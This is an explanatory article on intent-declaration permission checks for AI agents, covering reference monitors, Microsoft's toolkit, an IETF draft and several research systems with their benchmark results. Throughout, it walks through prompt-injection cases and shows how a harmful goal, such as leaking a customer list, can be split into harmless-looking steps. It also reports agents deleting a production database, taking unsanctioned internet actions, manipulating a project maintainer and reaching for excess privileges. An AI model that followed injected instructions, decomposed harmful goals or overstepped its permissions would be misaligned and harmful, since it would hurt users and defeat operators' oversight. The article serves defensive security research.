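# Declared intent as a permission check for AI agents, and harmful goals split into harmless-looking steps

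## How agents get permission to act, and three ways a harmful action arises

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending an email, reading a database table, changing a file or placing an order. Because a mistaken action can do damage that a mistaken sentence cannot, the organisations that run agents put permission checks between the model and its tools. Most of these checks depend on who is acting and what they are allowed to access. Some also consider purpose. The agent, its user or its operator (the organisation that sets the agent up) states what the work is for, which is the declared intent, and the software allows only actions that fit it. This kind of check is an intent gate. Critics object that anyone with a harmful goal can split it into steps that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition, and declare an innocent purpose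 for each one.

Intent gates are still mostly a research idea. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may open, fifteen asked a person to approve individual actions, and fourteen accepted written policies. None automatically checked each action against the user's original prompt, although five of the research papers in the same survey propose doing so. Wang and colleagues interpret this absence as practitioners' judgment against the idea, but it may just as well reflect how new the idea was.

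### From a request to a tool call

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. The scaffolding then either runs the function or blocks it.

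Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, follow a cooking assistant through one job. The user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and for the ingredients. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. Each result comes back to the model as text before the model proposes its next action. They write one step as

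a_t ∼ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where a_t is the action at step t, f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and M_t is stored memory. The user's prompt is thus only one input among several. A web page that the agent read two steps ago sits in the record too, and it can sway the next action just as the user's words can.

For this reason, security researchers do not treat the model's choice of a tool as permission to use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says "the model proposes", and the system around the model still has to decide. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026) calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, must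 check every action and allow or refuse it. A monitor inside the model could be manipulated in the same ways as the model, and a monitor that some actions can bypass gives no protection against those actions.

### What the monitor checks

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may carry it out. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid access token, the digital pass that software presents in place of a password, and still lack the authority for a specific request. A role is a set of permissions attached to a job, so that everyone in "support staff" can read customer tickets. A scope is a label on an access token that names the kinds of operation the token allows. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing these tokens. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and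 colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as the primary way to authorize agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools.

Scopes are coarse. One that permits sending email does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. When a user types "summarize and send the report", the model works out which operations that goal requires, but the token does not record them. Newer extensions to OAuth can attach structured details to a single transaction, but Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for a human-approved purpose that the receiving server could enforce. An intent gate is one attempt to address this problem, which NIST was asking the public about in February 2026. The questions Booth and colleagues listed included how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

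Booth and colleagues also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Engineers can at least list in advance what ordinary software will do. Two closely related ideas come from older security research. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions at the prompting of someone who lacks them. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants one specific right to it.

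### Why agents hold more than a task needs

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about with its permissions, and it usually goes well beyond what the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store projects in repositories. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository the user can access. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools for that repository. In a reported incident, an attacker exploited this kind of excess access, using a malicious instruction in a public repository to make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them.

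A token that could only read that one repository would have stopped the attack. But it would also have kept the agent from doing the user's next task, fixing a broken build, which requires writing code. The task after that might involve another repository. A fixed set of permissions broad enough for all of an agent's work will therefore often be too broad for any single task.

Common habits add to agents' excess permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, lists several: people give agents their own passwords, developers issue long-lived keys that give access to a whole service, companies assign broad roles, and agents run on a laptop under the user's account, where they can do whatever the user can. Parkinson and colleagues cite figures from conventional computing that show how widespread excess permissions are. In one vendor's analysis,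 cloud accounts used 1% of the permissions they held, and another count found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure measures AI agents, but agents inherit the same permission arrangements.

Agents sometimes use the surplus permissions they are given. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports a test of eleven models that had access to both sufficient lower-privilege tools and stronger ones. Most of the models sometimes picked the stronger tool. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time, but newer models have since replaced them, so the rates are dated. More tellingly, when a tool failed, many agents switched to a broader one instead of trying another narrow one. The benchmark *FORTIS* (2026), which covers ordinary work with no attacker present, also found that models used excess privilege. When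 asked to handle several items, they chose a tool that spans many resources even though they could have used a single-item tool repeatedly.

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems.

### Who knows the goal, and who writes the declaration

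OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on a web-browsing agent, sorts risks by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned". NIST likewise separates attacks through hostile data from harm done by uncompromised models, though its notice did not seek comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. The same division yields three sources of harm: the malicious user, the hijacked agent and the straying agent. For an intent gate, they differ in who knows the harmful goal and who writes the declaration.

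A malicious user who gives an agent a task knows the goal and has reason to hide it. If the declaration is the user's own request, the user can write it to conceal that goal. If the agent draws up a plan from the request, the plan is based on the same deception, and the agent may have no sign that anything is wrong. Only a declaration by the operator is outside the user's control, but an operator who writes in advance for all users can say little about one task. OpenAI reported that its Operator agent refused 97% of harmful tasks in an internal test, but those scenarios contained a harmful prompt, either at the start or partway through, and a user with a good cover story can avoid writing one.

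An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. NIST defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker plants text where the agent is likely to find it instead of addressing the agent. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular projects and set one up, and the description file of the chosen project contains an instruction for any AI to download and run a program. The user doesn't know the goal of the outsider who planted the instruction, so the user's request is an honest declaration.

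The agent's own plan is also honest if the agent writes it before reading anything hostile. If the agent instead writes a new justification for each tool call, the later ones are less trustworthy, because the attacker's text is already in the agent's record and can influence what it writes.

A straying agent causes harm through its own choices, often by mistake, without anyone else asking for it. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. In such cases, no one has a harmful goal, and the agent's declared intent is sincere.

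Other cases look more purposeful. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 times across several models. In ten runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One was an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public project, and another was a campaign to manipulate the project's maintainer into approving it. The agents did not break out of the test environment, which allowed them to do more than anyone intended. When an agent pursues something its user never asked for, the goal exists, if anywhere, inside the model that also writes the plan. The user has still described the task honestly, but the request does not mention the steps the agent adds.

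The tool call can look identical whichever of these lies behind it. Siu and colleagues use the deletion of a file, which is tidying up in one setting and sabotage in another, and conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context. They propose four conditions for a secure action:

- the agent pursues an authorized objective;
- the individual action serves that objective;
- the instruction comes from an authenticated source;
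- information stays within permission boundaries.

A hijacked agent fails two conditions, because its instructions come from the wrong source and its action does not serve the user's objective. A logged-in malicious user with a plausible request appears to meet both, so stopping the harmful action depends mostly on the condition on information flow.

### An invented example: the customer list

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an agent that can read the customer table, write files to a shared folder and invite outsiders to that folder. Staff need all three permissions in an ordinary week. The agent can also use them to give the customer list to an outsider, which is the harmful goal, in three tool calls. It reads the table for the declared purpose of checking the quality of the records. It then writes a copy to the shared folder, with backup as the declared purpose, and invites an outside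 address to the folder, with collaboration as the declared purpose.

Every call passes authentication and falls within the agent's role and scopes, and each description fairly represents its action. One call reads the customer data and a separate call brings in the outsider, so no single call involves both. The full sequence could also be legitimate, since a company might have good reasons to clean up a list, save it and open the folder to its auditor.

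The three sources of harm produce these calls in different ways. A malicious employee asks for the quality check, the backup and the invitation as separate jobs, perhaps on separate days, and writes all three descriptions. If the agent is hijacked, an honest employee asks only for the quality check, but a note planted in one customer record contains an instruction to save a copy and share it. The employee's declaration covers only the reading, so the later calls have no description unless the agent is allowed to write one itself. If the agent strays, the employee wants the records checked by Friday, and the agent decides that using an outside contractor is the quickest way. Nobody has lied to the agent, and it writes the descriptions of the backup and the invitation itself.

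Proposals for dealing with such a case fall into four groups. In the first, the reference monitor refuses any tool call outside the plan the agent stated at the start. The second derives permissions from the user's request, giving the agent only what each task calls for. The third fixes which data the agent can reach and where it can send them, regardless of any stated reason. The fourth checks each action together with the ones that came before it.

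## Holding an agent to the plan it states

Microsoft points out in a post about its Copilot Studio agents that ordinary permissions determine whether an agent can call a service, but not whether it should. Suppose an agent is allowed to read account balances and transfer money, and a user asks it only for a balance. If the agent makes a transfer, the permission check allows it. If the agent had first stated that it would only read the balance, the transfer would contradict that statement, and software could detect the contradiction without banking-specific rules.

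It makes sense for the agent to write this statement itself, because users know what result they want but often don't know which tool calls will produce it, and the agent has to work out the steps anyway. If it does so before reading any outside material, a later hijacking will show up as a departure from the plan. If the agent is already straying when it writes the plan, it must either declare the objectionable step, where an approver may notice it, or leave the step out and run into the check when it tries to take it.

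A declaration also helps accident investigators. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, argues that ordinary logs record only what an agent did, so investigators have to reconstruct why. If the system signs and stores the declaration before the agent acts, nobody can invent it afterwards. Sato also argues that permission rules can't distinguish between two agents that request the same action on the same record, even if one is following a person's instruction and the other is acting on its own inference. A declaration adds information that the rules can take into account.

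### Declare, approve, execute, verify

Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package for controlling agents, on 2 April 2026. Microsoft's developer tutorial *Intent-Based Authorization* demonstrates one of the toolkit's features, an intent gate, on a payment agent.

The agent first declares a list of planned actions. In the example, it plans to read a balance and transfer funds, with a maximum transfer amount of 1,000. The plan expires after 300 seconds. A person or an automated rule then approves it, and the agent starts work. Each tool call must pass the operator's ordinary policy and then the intent check, so an approved plan can't allow anything the policy forbids. At the end, the toolkit reports how the planned actions compare with the ones the agent carried out.

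Microsoft calls any action outside the plan "drift". In the tutorial, the payment agent reads the balance as planned and then tries to delete an account, an action it never declared. Under the default setting, called "soft block", the deletion goes ahead. The agent's trust score drops by 50 points, the toolkit records the event, and in a live system an alert would go out. The final report lists the deletion as unplanned and the transfer as missed. It still gives the plan's final state as "completed", although the toolkit also has a "violated" state.

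The strict setting, "hard block", refuses undeclared actions. In the tutorial, a second agent declares only that it will generate a report, so the check refuses its attempt to send an email. The remaining setting also refuses the action but prompts the agent to submit a new plan. Microsoft recommends the default for monitoring in production, the strict setting for high-security environments, and the new-plan setting for regulated work.

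The lenient default has some merit, because agents often find halfway through a job that they need a step nobody foresaw, and a strict gate would block those steps too. But lowering the trust score does not undo damage such as a deleted account. The feature can refuse an action only under the other two settings, so under the default it works as an alarm rather than an intent gate.

The tutorial declares the limit of 1,000 but never attempts a transfer, so it doesn't show what happens when a transfer exceeds that limit. The intent check runs only on calls that include a plan identifier. Calls without one are checked only against the ordinary policy, so an operator who wants the intent check to cover every action has to require the identifier by some other means.

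The toolkit also covers agents that hand work to other agents, a use that Microsoft (2026) promoted in a post of 14 May. A coordinating agent declares a plan, and any agent working for it can declare a child plan containing some or all of the same actions. In the tutorial, the coordinator may read balances, transfer funds and generate reports, while its helper declares only report generation. When another helper tries to declare a deletion outside the coordinator's plan, the toolkit raises an error. Security engineers use the term attenuation for this rule that a party can narrow the permissions it passes on but not widen them. This rule keeps helpers within the coordinator's plan, however broad that plan is.

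The software is still changing, so the defaults in the tutorial may not hold for every release. In the notes for version 3.7.0, released on 18 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) describes the packages as a public preview and warns that updates may break existing code. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment, mentions further upheaval in version 4 and advises companies to wait for stable packages before committing to using it in production.

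### Adding a reason to each action

Microsoft's intent record contains the agent's planned actions, its identity, the expiry time and the drift setting. It has no field for the purpose of those actions, but Sato's proposal adds one.

Sato submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under the proposal, an agent sends a declaration to a reference monitor before every action. The agent names the action and describes the goal in up to 500 characters. It also classifies its reasoning, for example as applying a rule, following an instruction or drawing an inference, and explains that reasoning in up to 1,000 characters. Finally, it gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and indicates whether a person should decide. The monitor signs and logs the declaration before applying any policy, so there is a record even if the policy blocks the action.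 If the agent has declared that it needs human judgment, the action waits for a person even when the policy would allow it.

In the version of 10 June 2026, Sato gives sample rules that use these fields. One permits a payment only if the agent classifies its reasoning as following an instruction. Another permits an agent to close a booking only if its stated confidence is at least 0.8. Both rely on the agent's own report. The format requires the agent to identify who gave the instruction, but the payment rule checks only the classification. A third rule, which forbids an action after three refusals, is more reliable because the monitor counts the refusals itself.

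The handling of refusals is the weakest part of the design. When the policy refuses an action, the monitor must tell the agent which fields of its declaration it would have had to change to get approval. Sato wants this feedback to stop agents from wasting computation by repeating the same failed request. Yet one sample message in the version of 30 June points the agent to a required confidence of 0.75 or above, and an agent can meet that requirement by writing a higher number. The same document forbids such messages from revealing policy thresholds. Sato recognises the danger of inflated confidence and proposes a warning when more than 40% of an agent's high-confidence declarations end in refusal or referral to a person. Operators also must not grant extra privileges on stated confidence alone.

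After each action, the monitor checks whether the agent kept to its declaration by comparing the names of the declared and executed actions, which must match exactly. It does not compare the goal or the explanation, which are included for people who read the log, and it is not required to pass them to the policy. Sato acknowledges that the declaration records the agent's intent and "does not verify it"; whether agents' statements are reliable is a separate question. In the version of 10 June, a mismatch stopped the session until a person had reviewed the case, but the version of 30 June requires only a warning.

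The later version also adds an endorsement step before work starts. The agent submits the outcome it expects and the credentials of the person or operator authorising it, and the monitor checks that the outcome is possible for the object in question and within the agent's mandate. Sato divides agents into classes and makes endorsement compulsory for Class 3. The document is inconsistent about Class 2. Its introduction requires the monitor to reject declarations without an endorsement, but its detailed rules only require the monitor to log that the endorsement is missing.

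Such loose ends are normal at this stage. The IETF lists Sato, of MyAuberge K.K., as the only author. The IETF does not endorse individual drafts like this one, and in its standard notice it tells readers to cite drafts only as "work in progress". The 30 June version expires on 30 December 2026.

### Whether to believe a stated purpose

Database researchers dealt with declared purposes two decades earlier. They started from privacy policies, such as a company's promise to use customers' details only for billing. Such a promise restricts what the data may be used for but not which employees may see them, so permissions based on a person's role cannot enforce it. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2004) had users attach a purpose to every query, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing". The database then compared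 that purpose with labels on the data.

The purposes form a tree. "General purpose" is at the top, "marketing" lies below it, and marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, AIP, and a set of prohibited ones, PIP. In the notation of Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, a query with access purpose AP complies if

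AP ∈ AIP↓ and AP ∉ PIP↕

where AIP↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and PIP↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. Suppose a customer allows general use but prohibits third-party marketing. A query for "marketing" fails, because that purpose could include the prohibited kind. A query for direct marketing passes. Vagueness therefore counts against the requester, which is a useful property that neither Microsoft's list of actions nor Sato's free text has.

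All this depends on the stated purpose being true. In 2004 Byun and colleagues wrote that taking users at their word "requires complete trust on the users", and they considered two alternatives. A company could register each application for one purpose, but that fails for complex applications that use data for several purposes, as a general-purpose AI agent does. Or the system could infer the purpose from context. If someone in the shipping department uses a certain application during business hours to look up a customer's address, the purpose is presumably shipping.

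In their 2005 paper, the user still states a purpose, but the system checks it against the user's role. In their example, only members of the e-marketing team whose assigned task is sending service updates may state that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, also verify purposes using the user's attributes, the context and the authorization policies.

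These checks confirm that a person is entitled to a purpose, but not that the person actually has it. A team member who looks up addresses at 11 am to sell them to a competitor states the same purpose as a colleague sending an update, and both get the addresses. Checks on role and time still have some value because they reduce the number of people who can falsely claim a given purpose.

### What the gate leaves to the approver

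With Microsoft's strict setting, an action a that refers to an approved plan goes ahead only if

policy permits a, and a ∈ P

where P is the list of actions in the plan. The gate can settle whether a belongs to P. Whether P was a sensible thing to approve is up to the approver, and the tutorial has little to offer on that point. Approval there is a single command containing the plan's identifier, with no criteria, and the approver may be another program. If that program accepts every plan, an agent can pass all the later checks by listing in advance whatever it is going to do. A person who clicks "approve" without reading produces the same result.

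Even a careful approver can judge only what the plan contains. "Transfer funds, at most 1,000" leaves out the recipient, which is probably the first thing a bank's fraud department would check. The plan could specify the recipient through limits on inputs, but often the agent doesn't know the recipient when it writes the plan, because finding the right invoice is part of the task. The agent then has to declare either a broad plan that leaves room for harmful actions or a narrow one that stops the work at the first unexpected step.

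Letting the agent file a new plan eases this problem but weakens one of the main arguments for declarations, because the agent has read outside material by the time it writes the second plan. A hijacked agent may add the attacker's step to that plan and ask for approval. Revised plans therefore need closer scrutiny than original ones, but an approver who has already approved one plan may well check the revision less carefully. Other designs derive permissions from the user's request instead of letting the agent choose P.

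### One declaration or three

The earlier customer list example has three steps: reading, copying and inviting an outsider. Suppose first that the company requires one plan for the whole job and uses the strict setting.

If a malicious employee asks for all three steps, the approver sees them together in the plan and can ask whose address it is. This is an advantage over checking one call at a time. But if the employee says the address belongs to an auditor and the approver believes it, all three calls match the plan and the final report shows no drift.

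The gate does better against a hijacked agent. The agent bases its plan on the honest employee's request, so the plan includes only the reading. When the planted note leads the agent to write a copy, the strict setting blocks the copy and the outsider gets nothing. Microsoft's default setting would allow both the copy and the invitation unless the ordinary policy forbade them, and the outsider would get the list unless somebody reacted to the first alert in time. When an agent strays by deciding to use a contractor, the approver can remove that step if it appears in the plan, and the strict gate stops it if the agent decides later.

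Suppose the malicious employee submits the three steps as separate jobs, each with its own plan. The approver sees a data check on Monday, a backup on Tuesday and a new collaborator for a folder on Wednesday. The agent carries out exactly the one action in each plan, so the three reports show no deviations and the trust score doesn't change. Microsoft's records link a child plan to its parent, but they have no field for linking independent plans. If the plans expire after five minutes, as in the tutorial, Monday's expires long before Wednesday's begins.

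Sato's log would contain all three declarations. The format lets an agent give several declarations the same goal identifier, but the agent assigns the identifiers itself and has no reason to link three jobs that look unrelated. An investigator could piece the sequence together later, but by then the outsider would have the list.

Purpose labels on the customer table would apply to the first step, and a query with the stated purpose "quality check" would pass if the labels allowed that use. Even a label prohibiting disclosure to third parties would not prevent the later steps, because the 2004 model by Byun and colleagues does not cover the flow of information, and inviting someone to a folder is not a query on the table.

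## Deriving permissions from what the user asked for

An agent's plan is only as reliable as the agent, so several designs base permissions on the user's request instead. They use the request only to remove permissions. For example, an agent that can read, edit and share files keeps only read access during a task that requires nothing more.

In *Permission isn't purpose*, a blog post from the data company Databricks, Sinha and Zaharia argue for this approach using Omnigent, the company's open-source agent software. Like Microsoft, they object that ordinary identity checks don't account for the purpose of the current job. They call such checks "purpose-blind".

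Their example is an agent that checks data quality. It has separate tools for reading a table, posting to the team's dashboard and giving a person access to a table. The company can't simply remove the access tool because the agent needs it for other jobs, such as setting up a new analyst. A user asks the agent to check the customer table and post a summary. A text field that a customer might fill in contains a fake system note about an external audit, with an instruction to give an outside address read access. Without an intent policy, the agent grants the access, posts the summary and logs the grant as routine audit work, using only calls that its permissions allow.

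Omnigent's intent policy runs before every tool call and returns one of three verdicts: allow, ask a person, or deny. For the quality check, the policy allows reading, requires approval for the dashboard post, and denies granting access. In a repeat of the attack, the policy blocks the grant, a person approves the post, and the user gets the summary. The policy in this demonstration is just a verdict for each of three tools, which is enough because the attacker needs a tool that the quality check doesn't use.

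### Who sets the purpose

Omnigent doesn't let a running agent declare its own intent unsupervised, because an injected instruction could cause the model to declare a broad one. If an agent works unattended, its owner writes the intent into the agent's specification, which the agent can't change while it runs. If an agent works with a user, a person describes the purpose at the start of the session, the agent drafts a policy from the description, and the person approves it, though they may not review it carefully.

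Sinha and Zaharia also asked the agent to widen its intent so that it could finish the injected task. It couldn't, because its tools let it view and add policies but not edit, disable or remove them. A person must approve any addition, and even an approved one would not have lifted the existing block, because a single denial overrides any number of permissions. Microsoft's toolkit is less strict about approval, because another program may approve a revised plan.

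*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes that users should not have to grant permission separately. Under its scheme, submitting a concrete task authorizes the calls needed to carry it out faithfully, and the permission ends with the task. A call outside the task opens a dialog with the user. The scheme suits specific requests, such as paying a named person a stated sum. The vaguer the request, the more interpretation it needs before software can enforce it.

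Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, name the stages of that interpretation. Expressed intent is the request as the user wrote it. Inferred intent is the software's interpretation of the request. Authorized intent is the part of that interpretation that the agent's standing permissions allow. If a user asks for a download of last month's records and the agent has no permission to export, the export is part of the inferred intent but not the authorized intent. The system stores its interpretation in an intent certificate, a short-lived record that lists the kinds of action the request calls for, the records or amounts it covers, and an expiry time. Zhu and Wang do not claim to capture what the user privately wants.

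### Narrowing the agent's standing permissions

Zhu and Wang state their central rule as

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

where P_session(u) is what the agent may do while it works on request u, P_static(a) is what the operator lets application a do in general, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The rule limits the damage from misreading a request. The agent may end up with more permissions than the job needs, but never with more than it had before. For this reason Zhu and Wang are willing to let a language model write the certificate even though they don't trust it.

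The certificate takes effect at two points. It first shortens the list of tools that the model sees, so that a request for a summary hides the export and delete tools. Hiding tools isn't enough, because the model can still use a visible tool on the wrong record or for the wrong amount. The reference monitor therefore also checks each call's payload, meaning the inputs the model has filled in. A call to tool t with payload x and estimated effect ê fits the certificate if

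Class(t) ⊆ I⁺, Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅, B_R(x) = 1 and B_E(ê) = 1

Here I⁺ and I⁻ are the allowed and denied kinds of action, B_R tests whether the payload stays within the resources the user named, and B_E tests whether the effect stays within the limits of the request. If a user asks the agent to create an entry for 23.50, a payload of 2,350 fails the check, even though the agent has the right tool and permission to use it. Likewise, permission to delete record 123 doesn't cover record 124.

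Only the user's authenticated message can contribute to the certificate. Attachments, web pages, tool results, the agent's earlier replies and its stored memory can influence the agent's plan, but they can't add permissions. Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user writes "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the system first issues a certificate for searching and showing. It issues a second one for deletion only after the user has picked a record, so the agent can't delete anything while it is still reading material that might contain an attack.

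If every action passes through the monitor, the formula guarantees that the agent stays within its standing permissions, however badly the model misreads the request. It keeps the agent within the request itself only if the certificate also describes the request correctly and the software correctly estimates what each call will do. For example, a certificate that omits the limit on an amount satisfies the rule but still lets through an entry that the user never asked for.

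### Testing certificates

Zhu and Wang built their system on OpenPort, their earlier gateway, which already turns many changes into drafts for a person to review. Their first test used 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were benign and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. The test did not use a language model, and Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates for the main condition themselves. Their failure measure fell from 1.0 with OpenPort alone to 0 with certificates.

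This measure counts a failure if a visible high-risk tool isn't justified by the request, or if the system accepts an action that conflicts with the request. The certificates hid unneeded tools and stopped unjustified drafts, but they didn't reduce completed unsafe actions because the rate was zero in both conditions.

The second test was harder because language models wrote the certificates and planned the actions. Three open-weight models each attempted 34 synthetic tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials, 198 of them attacks or ambiguous requests. The system completed no unsafe actions but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as "unsafe accepted authority", which covers any action that conflicts with the request but that the system lets through as a draft, a preview, a request for confirmation or a completed action. The rate of unsafe accepted authority ranged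 from 0.09 with Llama-3.3-70B to 0.27 with Qwen3-Next-80B. A draft changes nothing until someone approves it, but it takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead the reviewer into approving it.

The zero is much less impressive because the system didn't complete any of the 108 benign trials without review either. It produced a reviewable draft in 36, and in another 67 the model wrote a malformed call. Zhu and Wang also acknowledge that they didn't run the same models with OpenPort alone, so the zero can't be credited to the certificates. Other systems have this problem too. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether permission checks block an operation when it is unauthorized and allow it when it is authorized, and found that many blocks came from failed reviews, not correct refusals.

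The unsafe drafts got through mainly because the models were better at recognising the kind of action than its limits. In a separate test with 55 tasks per model, they identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time but the right resources only 18% to 58% of the time. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the amount was larger than the user asked for and the certificate's limit was missing or too weak. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the model to an action that looked like an ordinary request to create a record. Current models are well ahead of these and may extract limits more accurately.

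Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules. Requiring precise limits in each certificate reduced the overall rate of unsafe accepted authority from 0.20 to 0.08, and a further check that put differently worded limits into a common form reduced it to zero. But the number of benign trials that produced a usable draft fell from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after examining the failures and didn't rerun the models, so the rules may do worse on new attacks.

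### Which text may supply which detail

A request seldom contains every detail of the actions it calls for. The agent takes the remaining details from documents, instructions and tool results, and a hijacker can plant a false one there. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, deal with this by ruling that each detail may come from only one kind of source. In their system, IntentCap, every action needs a lease, a short-lived permission made up of named fields. Four sources own the fields:

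- the user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals;
- workflow instructions, such as a company manual, supply the procedure;
- the tool's description supplies the inputs that the tool accepts;
- the working environment, including file contents and tool results, supplies observed values.

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue (a ticket) in a named GitHub repository. The two files and the repository come from the user's request, the procedure for extracting, saving and reporting comes from stored instructions, and the numbers come from the PDFs.

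A language model then drafts a lease for creating the issue. It copies the repository name from the user's request and records where in the request the name appears. The text of the issue may draw on the PDFs. The lease covers one issue and expires after the agent uses it. A checker written in ordinary code, without a language model, confirms that each field comes from its proper source and that the lease stays within what the user authorized. If hidden text in a PDF directs the agent to a different repository, the checker refuses the call because that repository's name isn't in the user's request.

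The same rule catches accidents. The program that extracts the tables might return all the text of a PDF as one block, and the agent might mistake a table heading for the repository name and try to file the issue in the wrong place. The checker blocks this call on the same grounds, without needing to determine whether the wrong name came from an attacker.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. To test whether the four-way division matters, they merged all the sources into one trusted pool. The checker then accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. When they merged only two of the sources, it wrongly accepted 43% to 50%.

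These are good results for the checker, but they are weaker evidence about an agent in use, because a replay feeds recorded events to the checker and no live agent reacts to a refusal by trying something else. Zheng and colleagues leave end-to-end attack tests to future work, along with attacks designed to fool the source labeler or the model that drafts leases. The checker relies heavily on the source labels. When a user pastes a document into a message, for example, the user's words and someone else's arrive together, and the prototype cautiously bars such text from setting destinations or approvals.

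A detail can also come from a trusted source and still be wrong. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. No attacker is involved, and a check based only on the address's source accepts it because the directory is trusted. In 50 such cases, a check of this kind let every wrong detail through. Their system, IntentFlow, compares the detail with the request and stopped all 50.

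A rule requiring every value to appear word for word in the request would also have stopped all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because people write "my manager" instead of an email address. IntentFlow accepted all 50 legitimate tasks by looking up such phrases in a directory that Ameur and colleagues had compiled by hand. They also gave the system the correct reading of each request, so the test didn't measure how well a model would extract that reading itself.

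### Having a model describe the call and rules decide

Rules about sources and limits require someone to define what each tool's inputs mean. A simpler alternative is to show a language model the request and the proposed call and ask whether to allow the call. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) propose an approach between these two, in which the model answers fixed questions about the call and written rules turn the answers into a decision.

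In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. While looking through her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, poses as Alice and asks for the money to go to Eve. Both transfers use the same tool and the same amount, so a rule about the tool can't separate them. MetaPermit has the model answer five questions about each proposed call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
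- Is the request clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, as a necessary preliminary, as an optional extra, or not at all?
- Do the inputs fit the request?

For the transfer to Eve, the model classifies Alice's request as a clear request for an action, the risk as high and the tool as directly serving her goal, but the inputs as not fitting. The rules run in a fixed order, and the first one that matches decides the outcome. One rule denies any call whose inputs don't fit the request, so it blocks the transfer to Eve. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and tries again with Bob's account, and this time the rules allow the transfer.

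Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for injection attacks, and on an extension of it with more open-ended tasks, with 7,545 attack cases per model in total. With Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit. The agent completed 50% of the user's tasks with MetaPermit, down from 62% without it. Most of that loss came from the open-ended tasks. Completion of shopping tasks, for example, fell from 45% to 9%.

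They also compared MetaPermit with the simpler alternative, a direct allow-or-deny verdict from the same model, on smaller samples:

| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, five answers and rules | 0.20% | 45.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, direct verdict | 0.61% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, five answers and rules | 0.00% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, direct verdict | 0.25% | 12.8% |

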